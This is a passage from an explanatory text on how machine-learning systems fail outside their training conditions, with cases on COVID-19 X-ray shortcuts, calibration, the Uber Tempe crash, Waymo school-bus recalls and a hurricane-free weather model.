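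The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. Two simpler models, which might have relied less on shortcuts, showed the same gap. The task itself might also have changed, because X-rays in journals tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have clear lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

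They then used image attribution, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Their method gradually blends a reference image, here a COVID-negative one, into the image of interest and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each pixel along the way. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the images, the corners of the picture and the diaphragm.

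Such maps show where a model is sensitive but not what it would do if the feature changed, so the team trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but they often also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The altered images reliably fooled the detectors.

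The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's estimate for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%, while the positive patient's fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's estimate as much, and only four raised the negative patient's more. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images, and the estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. These single examples prove that a marker can decide the model's answer, but they do not measure how often that happens.

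External validation does not catch every shortcut, because some also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals they were not trained on. In the Valencia data, the beam had passed from front to back in 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones, so ranking the images by direction alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. At another hospital with a similar pattern, the same shortcut would have been mistaken for medical skill. In the first dataset the pattern was reversed, with 26% for the positive source and 40% for the NIH, which may have contributed to the Valencia model's poor score there.

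These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one such model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

The faults were common across the field. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers on COVID-19 imaging models and examined 61 in detail (62 in the journal version of 2021). They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Forty-seven of the 61 papers reported only internal tests. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one of them the "external" data included the images used to train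 the model. Several papers used X-rays of children as the negative examples, so a model could have scored well by telling children from adults.

DeGrave and Janizek suggested to Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images, so that the source no longer predicts the label. They had found that changing the data made much more difference than changing the network's design. Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one suspect feature, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut, but the method cannot rule out shortcuts that no one thought to check. It found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used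 public collection, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

### Where radiology models stand now

Hospitals now buy chest X-ray software trained on far larger collections, and outside researchers test it more often. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) applied a product trained on more than 300,000 X-rays to 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They checked its answers against CT scans, counting only abnormalities that were also visible on the X-ray. The software found 91% of fractures and 90% of collapsed lungs caused by escaped air, but only 64% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung fails to inflate. It found 77% of the cloudy areas typical of pneumonia and wrongly flagged 18% of the patients without them, so about half of these alarms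 were false. Everyone in the study had needed a CT scan, and false alarms would make up a larger share among healthier patients.

Products also differ in the errors they make. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools on 1,707 X-rays and found that one detected more fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other raised fewer false alarms for the same findings. A Brazilian trial protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, reports AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96, depending on the finding, in an external test on 1,092 X-rays, and notes a gap between these and the internal results.

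The typical size of the drop is hard to estimate. A 2025 review of six studies, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found lower performance outside the original setting in all six, but the losses ranged from slight to serious. A prostate model's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Another model kept its sensitivity when tested on older trauma patients, but its specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70%. But performance does not always drop. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, found three that had been tested externally, and they performed about as well as in their original setting or better.

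Regulatory clearance does not establish how well a product works at a particular hospital. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) found in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* that a lung-nodule tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and already in clinical use often disagreed with radiologists' reports at Massachusetts General Hospital. The hospital therefore could not assume that the tool would match its own standard for reading scans, although the disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong, since radiologists also miss nodules.

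Overall, performance dropped much less in the recent results than for the 2020 COVID-19 models. The size of the drop still depends on the abnormality and the patients, so a hospital can't infer its own error rate from a published average.

### Equal scores, different models

Shortcuts in the COVID-19 datasets were so strong that almost any model would have learned them. A different problem arises when several solutions fit the training data and the right one fits no better than the others. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. This happened on a small scale in the braking example, where the cubic and the kv² curve were almost equally accurate between 5 and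 20 m/s but disagreed by 24 metres at 30 m/s.

In one experiment the researchers trained the same network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. They changed only the random seed, which determines things such as the starting parameters. On the standard test the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Models with nearly the same standard score could easily differ by five points on the pixelated test, and the standard score gave little indication of which would do better.

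The fall in the average is ordinary distribution shift, but the spread between the models indicates underspecification, because nothing in the data or design accounts for it. Larger training sets reduce the fall more reliably than they reduce the spread. A bigger network first trained on about 300 million images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on low-contrast photographs its standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than double ResNet-50's.

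D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a medical model designed for real use, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, by more than chance would readily explain, although only 287 images came from the new camera.

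A successful external test therefore applies only to the particular set of parameters tested. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same data with the same code, the new version may have learned a different solution and needs the external test again. Developers can also train several versions and keep one that passes the relevant tests, provided they confirm the choice on further data.

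### The Air Force target recogniser

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then switched to a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was then right perhaps 25% of the time but was confident that it was right 90% of the time. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

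These remarks are the only public record of the test. Simpson did not say how many images it contained, what counted as a correct answer or what kind of model was tested. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the programme can tell which change caused the poor result. Varying them one at a time would have shown this. The program was not a weapon in use, although Air Force Times later wrote that it had scored 25% "in real conditions".

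Simpson's diagnosis is plausible. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that a model becomes brittle when too much of its training data comes from one vantage point. The usual remedy is to collect more varied data, but armed forces may have plenty of overhead images of a foreign missile and very few from any other angle. They increasingly fill the gap with artificial images. Poor conditions also reduce the accuracy of systems in service. According to Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

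Simpson worried more about confident errors than about low accuracy. An operator who sees a confidence of 30% can look again or wait for another image, but is more likely to act when the confidence is 90%.

### How to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, 90% are correct. To measure this, testers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence. In each group they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then they average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

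calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The table applies this to 100 hypothetical answers at a familiar camera angle and 100 at a new one. The totals for the new angle match Simpson's remarks if his 90% was the program's average confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, familiar angle | Gap (points) | Right, new angle | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
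| 95% | 60 | 56 (93%) | 2 | 15 (25%) | 70 |
| 85% | 30 | 26 (87%) | 2 | 6 (20%) | 65 |
| 75% | 10 | 8 (80%) | 5 | 4 (40%) | 35 |
| All answers | 100 | 90 (90%) | 2 | 25 (25%) | 65 |

The calibration error is 2 percentage points at the familiar angle and 65 at the new one, although the stated confidences are identical. Calibration, like accuracy, therefore depends on both the model and the source of the cases. A low calibration error also does not make a model useful, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

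Calibration can fail even when a model ranks cases as well as before. Suppose that an X-ray corresponds to a 50% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images show the disease. At the NIH, where 1.2% do, an identical image has much lower odds:

new odds = old odds × (0.012/0.988) ÷ (0.342/0.658) ≈ 0.023

That is a probability of about 2%. A model that still reports 50% is badly overconfident, though it may still rank patients correctly. Zech and colleagues measured calibration slopes, which equal 1 when the observed frequency of disease rises at the same rate as the prediction. The slope was 0.047 for the model trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, and 10.4 for the model trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. If label shift is the only change, and the hospital knows the new frequency of the disease, the formula above corrects the error without retraining.

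Later studies also find that a model can rank patients better than chance and still be poorly calibrated. The uveal melanoma review describes a model whose AUROC was 0.849 in development and 0.861 on outside patients, but whose calibration on the outside patients was poor. *Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT*, a 2025 study, reports that a previously published model still ranked outside patients better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.70, but only 47% of its yes-or-no answers were right. The study suggests that overconfidence was a cause. D'Amour and colleagues found that two copies of their eye-disease model had almost the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

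Often nobody can check a model's calibration. Basar and colleagues could not assess it at any of the four hospitals because they had only the commercial product's yes-or-no outputs, without the underlying probabilities.

### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar images

The cost function is part of the explanation. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% cuts the cost from 0.105 to 0.010, and any further increase cuts it again. Once a large network classifies every training image correctly, more training can still lower the cost by making the probabilities more extreme. Developers commonly correct for this by shrinking the model's scores by a constant factor fitted on held-out data. This correction suits data from the same source as the held-out data, but may not work elsewhere.

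The shape of the network matters too. A classifier with two possible answers computes a score s and converts it into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Xu and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's output tends to follow a straight line far outside the training data. If its score is 2 at some distance and grows in proportion to distance, it is 4 at twice the distance and 8 at four times. The stated confidence rises from 88% to 98% and then to 99.97%, even though the training data provide less and less support for the answer. Confidence does not rise this way in directions where the line is flat, or in the image models that drift towards a typical answer.

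A network's last layer may also represent an unfamiliar image much like a familiar one, because training only requires the network to keep features that separate the training classes. If a missile seen from above happens to produce the same internal features as some object seen from the side, the network will give both the same label with the same confidence. Most classifiers also have no "none of these" output, so their probabilities must add up to 100% across the classes they were trained on.

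### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Novelty detection is meant to flag inputs that differ from the training data so that a person can take over. The easiest method is to reject answers with low confidence, which Varshney warned about. In the invented example, rejecting every answer below 80% confidence at the new angle would slightly lower accuracy, from 25% to 23%, because four of the ten rejected answers are correct.

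Another method makes use of underspecification by training several copies of a model and treating disagreement between them as a warning. The results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this helps but misses many errors. Pairs of their ResNet-50 models disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary test photographs and on 50.9% of photographs in ObjectNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in less typical ways. However, the models were right on only 25.9% of the ObjectNet images, so an average pair gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of them, which is nearly half of the 49.1% on which the pair agreed. Agreement would be even less reassuring for the COVID-19 detectors, because copies trained on the same data would probably all learn to use the side markers.

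A detector can also compare new images with the training images. The hospital-recognition network of Zech and colleagues shows how sensitive such a comparison can be. It correctly identified 95.6% of the Indiana images, though it had trained on examples from Indiana, which a real novelty detector would not have. But the pneumonia models trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, though the Indiana result rests on only 39 cases. An alarm based on the source of the image would therefore have gone off for nearly every Indiana image with little reason. It might also miss a dangerous change, such as a different side marker in the corner of an otherwise ordinary X-ray.

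A novelty alarm can therefore alert a hospital or an air force that conditions have changed, but measuring how much accuracy has fallen takes labelled examples from the new conditions. Ten independent labelled images are enough to detect a failure as large as the Air Force's. A recogniser that was 90% accurate would get five or fewer of them right less than 0.2% of the time, while one that was 25% accurate would do so 98% of the time. Reliably detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would require roughly 300 labelled images, which may be hard to find when the target is a rare missile or a new disease.

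## The Uber test car that did not expect a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the hospital models, which had failed on images from unfamiliar places, the car was on a route that Uber's test fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, partly because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

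One can read this as a case of underfitting, although the official investigators did not use the term and gave the human operator's inattention as the probable cause.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. It sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified the woman as the car approached in the right-hand lane:

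| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
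| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit her at 39 mph, having slowed a little only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

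### Why the software could not predict her path

After classifying an object, the software normally assigned it a goal. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then used this goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still extrapolate the woman's path from her measured speed, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

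The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. Each time it switched between vehicle, bicycle and other, it treated the woman as a new object with no history, and usually as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a history, it used the goal for that class and predicted that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car.

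The software discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict the pedestrian's path. Based on the NTSB's lane widths and timings, she was about 3 m from the median (the strip dividing the two directions of traffic) when the radar detected her, and about 6 m from it 1.7 seconds later. At that pace she would be about 13 m from the median at impact, inside the car's lane, which lay roughly 10 to 14 m from the median. Real sensor readings are noisier than this, but a straight line through her earlier positions would have pointed to a collision almost four seconds ahead.

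A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before the impact, or even 2.6 seconds before, would have left enough time to stop. Uber limited the system's deceleration to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact.

### How far the crash fits the idea of underfitting

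Uber's prediction model was limited in a similar way to the straight line in the braking example, which would not bend however many measurements were added. The model could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. When an object's label changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle", the model had no way to link the two detections as one object moving steadily sideways. Data from another 50,000 trips along the same route would not have added either ability.

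Uber knew about jaywalking. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians. A similar test of the automated system, with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the car's path, could have exposed the fault.

Calling this underfitting is an interpretation, however. The NTSB describes "functional limitations" whose risk Uber did not manage adequately. It mentions machine learning only in passing and does not say which parts of the system had learned from data. The missing goal and the rule that discarded tracking history look like engineers' decisions. If so, training did not produce them and could not have removed them.

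The unstable classification is harder to attribute to underfitting, overfitting or a wrong cost function. In one passage the NTSB attributes the failure to recognise a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk, without explaining how the location affected the classification. Elsewhere it says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The published evidence does not establish the cause. If the training data included too few people pushing bicycles, more examples might have helped, and the fault would be underfitting from missing data, as with a weather model trained without any strong hurricanes.

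### The price of a false alarm

Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking beyond the system's normal limits. Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

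A short calculation shows what such a choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a detected hazard is real, F the cost of braking hard for a false alarm, and M the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. If braking always prevents the harm, braking at once has an average cost of (1 − p) × F, and not braking has an average cost of p × M. Braking is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

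An operator who can step in changes the result. If the operator prevents a share r of the collisions when the car does not brake, the cost of not braking falls to p × (1 − r) × M, and the threshold rises to F / (F + (1 − r) × M). With invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a missed hazard, relative to a false alarm | Threshold if the operator never reacts | Threshold if the operator prevents 95% of collisions |
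|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 67% |
| 100 times | 1% | 17% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 2% |

Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance of a real hazard, and a missed hazard is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. Leaving the braking to the operator is then the better policy if the operator is attentive. If the operator is looking at a phone, the expected harm is about five times that of braking at once. Uber's delay could be reasonable only if the operator was watching the road, which the software did not check.

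False alarms can be dangerous, because a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times between September 2016 and the crash, although the NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these collisions.

The braking rule had another flaw, which no choice of threshold would have fixed. If the hazard remained after the delay and maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard at all. The rule therefore treated an impact at 39 mph as no worse than one at 18 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² when the software registered the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, although with the gradual build-up that Uber's limits required, it would still have been 30 to 35 mph. The NTSB concluded that withholding the brakes when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing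 on public roads.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the British testing body Thatcham Research staged the crossing on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

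### What the investigators found about cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

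The NTSB listed three failings at Uber as contributing causes: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop paying attention. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Tests of the pedestrian's blood had found methamphetamine, which can severely affect perception and judgment.

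Uber had no safety division, no corporate safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in it. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more test cars. The remaining operator had no one else to help watch the road and also had to record events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. Uber also applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically, although the NTSB ruled out drugs and fatigue as factors in the operator's behaviour.

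The NTSB also criticized regulators. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before testing began. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them.

Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, disputes the NTSB's ranking of these causes. He agrees with the agency that an operator's vigilance inevitably fades after dozens of uneventful trips, and finds it inexplicable that it then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. The NTSB's own review of the research partly supports him, concluding that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If Uber could have predicted the lapse, a design that depended on constant attention was unsafe from the start. The sequence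 of events does not settle how to rank the causes, because an alert operator, Volvo's brakes or software that remembered where the woman had been could each probably have prevented her death. The software's failure was therefore necessary but not sufficient to cause it.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. The revised software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road anywhere, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the system brake hard even when this could only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system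 sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up an independent safety department.

At investigators' request, Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began to brake more than four seconds before that impact, which would have prevented the crash.

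This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the crash had prompted many of the changes, so the simulation result is more like a score on training data than a score on held-out data. The new version also contained other changes and recognised her as a pedestrian, so the result does not isolate the effect of the new path prediction. Uber said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

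### Robotaxis and school buses in 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis now carry passengers with no operator in the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had passed 100 million miles of automated driving by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Its most persistent problem with regulators concerns school buses. Drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing.

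NHTSA began an investigation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes how a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while students were getting off. A month later, NHTSA official Topka asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district in Austin, Texas, had requested after documenting 19 incidents.

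In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and explained why in a defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long used a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November, it had updated every affected car so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

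As in Tempe, the software was wrong about what another road user would do. The error arose because an update to one component had upset the balance between two aims, so it is closer to the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. Underfitting describes the fault poorly because the software could represent a stopped school bus and usually began by yielding to it.

The violations continued after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary, and the agency had not determined a probable cause. Talk1370's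 *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that investigators added an incident from 25 March to the same inquiry. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds Waymo's reply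 that it has received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, though, because the first event that Waymo linked to the defect did not lead to one.

Other cases from 2026 involve different faults. The NTSB is investigating a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a student, who reported minor injuries. In May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) recorded that on faster roads Waymo's cars might detect a flooded lane but only slow down, which was an inadequate response. Another recall covered cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo had no final software remedy for either fault when it announced the recalls. NHTSA reports that in the meantime Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps to deal with flooding, and restricted freeway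 driving because of the construction zones.

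## A weather model trained without strong hurricanes

The public record of the Tempe crash does not show whether Uber's software misclassified the woman because its training data contained too few people pushing bicycles. Finding out would have required retraining the software on different data. Atmospheric scientists ran an equivalent experiment on a weather model, removing every strong hurricane from its training data, retraining it, and testing it on some of the strongest storms of recent years. The retrained model forecast ordinary weather as well as before but badly underestimated the storms.

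### How an AI weather model works

Traditional weather models solve the equations of physics for the atmosphere, while AI weather models learn from examples of how the weather changed in the past. Most of these AI models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Because observations leave gaps, ECMWF runs a physics-based model and adjusts it to fit the observations, which gives a complete description of the atmosphere on a global grid.

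In each training example, the input is the state of the atmosphere at one time and the label is its state a few hours later. FourCastNet, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, uses 20 variables, including winds and air pressure, at grid points a quarter of a degree apart. It takes steps of six hours:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network and θ is its parameters. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps and an error in one step carries over into the next. A trained model runs at least 10,000 times faster than a physics-based one, so forecasters can run it many times from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the resulting forecasts, called an *ensemble*, indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

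Weather services now use these models every day. ECMWF put a single-forecast version of its model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts in July, alongside its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). That December, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own systems, including a hybrid of AI and physics-based ensembles that outperformed either kind alone in initial tests (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025).

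Even routine changes can take such a model outside its training data. AIFS starts each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of current conditions. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that a planned update to ECMWF's estimation method raised the first version's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF fixed most of the problem by training the new version of AIFS on examples of the updated estimates before that version and the new method went live in May 2026.

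### Removing the storms

Hurricanes and typhoons are both tropical cyclones, which forecasters rank from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, compared with a normal sea-level pressure of about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses this pressure to find strong storms in ERA5. It treats a reading below 988 hPa in the tropics as a sign of a Category 3–5 storm, and one below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours as Category 5. These categories are approximate because storms in ERA5 are weaker than the real ones.

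The researchers made five training sets from the data for 1979 to 2015. They trained FourCastNet on each set five times from different random starting parameters, which produced 25 models. They tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5.

| Version | Missing from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
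| Random removal | A random 25% of the data, but no strong storms | About the same as the full version |
| No strong storms | The 25% of the data with a Category 3–5 storm anywhere in the tropics | Far too weak |
| No strong Pacific storms | Data with Category 3–5 storms in the Western Pacific | Much better than with no strong storms, but worse than the full version |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Data with Category 3–5 storms in the North Atlantic | Much better than with no strong storms, but worse than the full version |

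Removing a strong storm meant discarding the whole global snapshot that contained it, including the ordinary weather elsewhere. The version trained with random snapshots removed controlled for this loss. It performed about as well as the full version, so the smaller amount of data can't explain why the version without strong storms failed.

The error was large for Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023. Each version of the model produced 255 forecasts, from five trained copies and 51 starting conditions. In almost all the forecasts from the full and random-removal versions, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and the pressure never fell below 980 hPa in the five days. According to a later article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the pressure in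 ERA5 fell to 960 hPa, so even the lowest pressure in these forecasts was about 20 hPa too high.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the version trained without strong storms predicted strengthening at first, but the strengthening slowed sharply near that threshold and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed the threshold, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

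A forecast of a moderate storm gives forecasters no reason to suspect an error. Disagreement between copies of a model exposes some errors in image classifiers, but it would not have helped with Hurricane Lee, because all 255 forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

### Why the usual scores did not show the gap

Sun and colleagues found that the full, random-removal and no-strong-storms versions had similar accuracy over the whole globe, over the tropics, and on Category 1 and 2 storms. The version without strong storms also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version, because large-scale winds steer a storm and those winds are not rare.

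A rough calculation shows how little a missed hurricane affects a global average. Suppose that the forecast pressure is 20 hPa too high everywhere within 200 km of a Category 5 storm's centre. That circle covers about 0.025% of the Earth's surface, and about 5% of the snapshots in the training data contain a storm this strong. The average squared error therefore rises by

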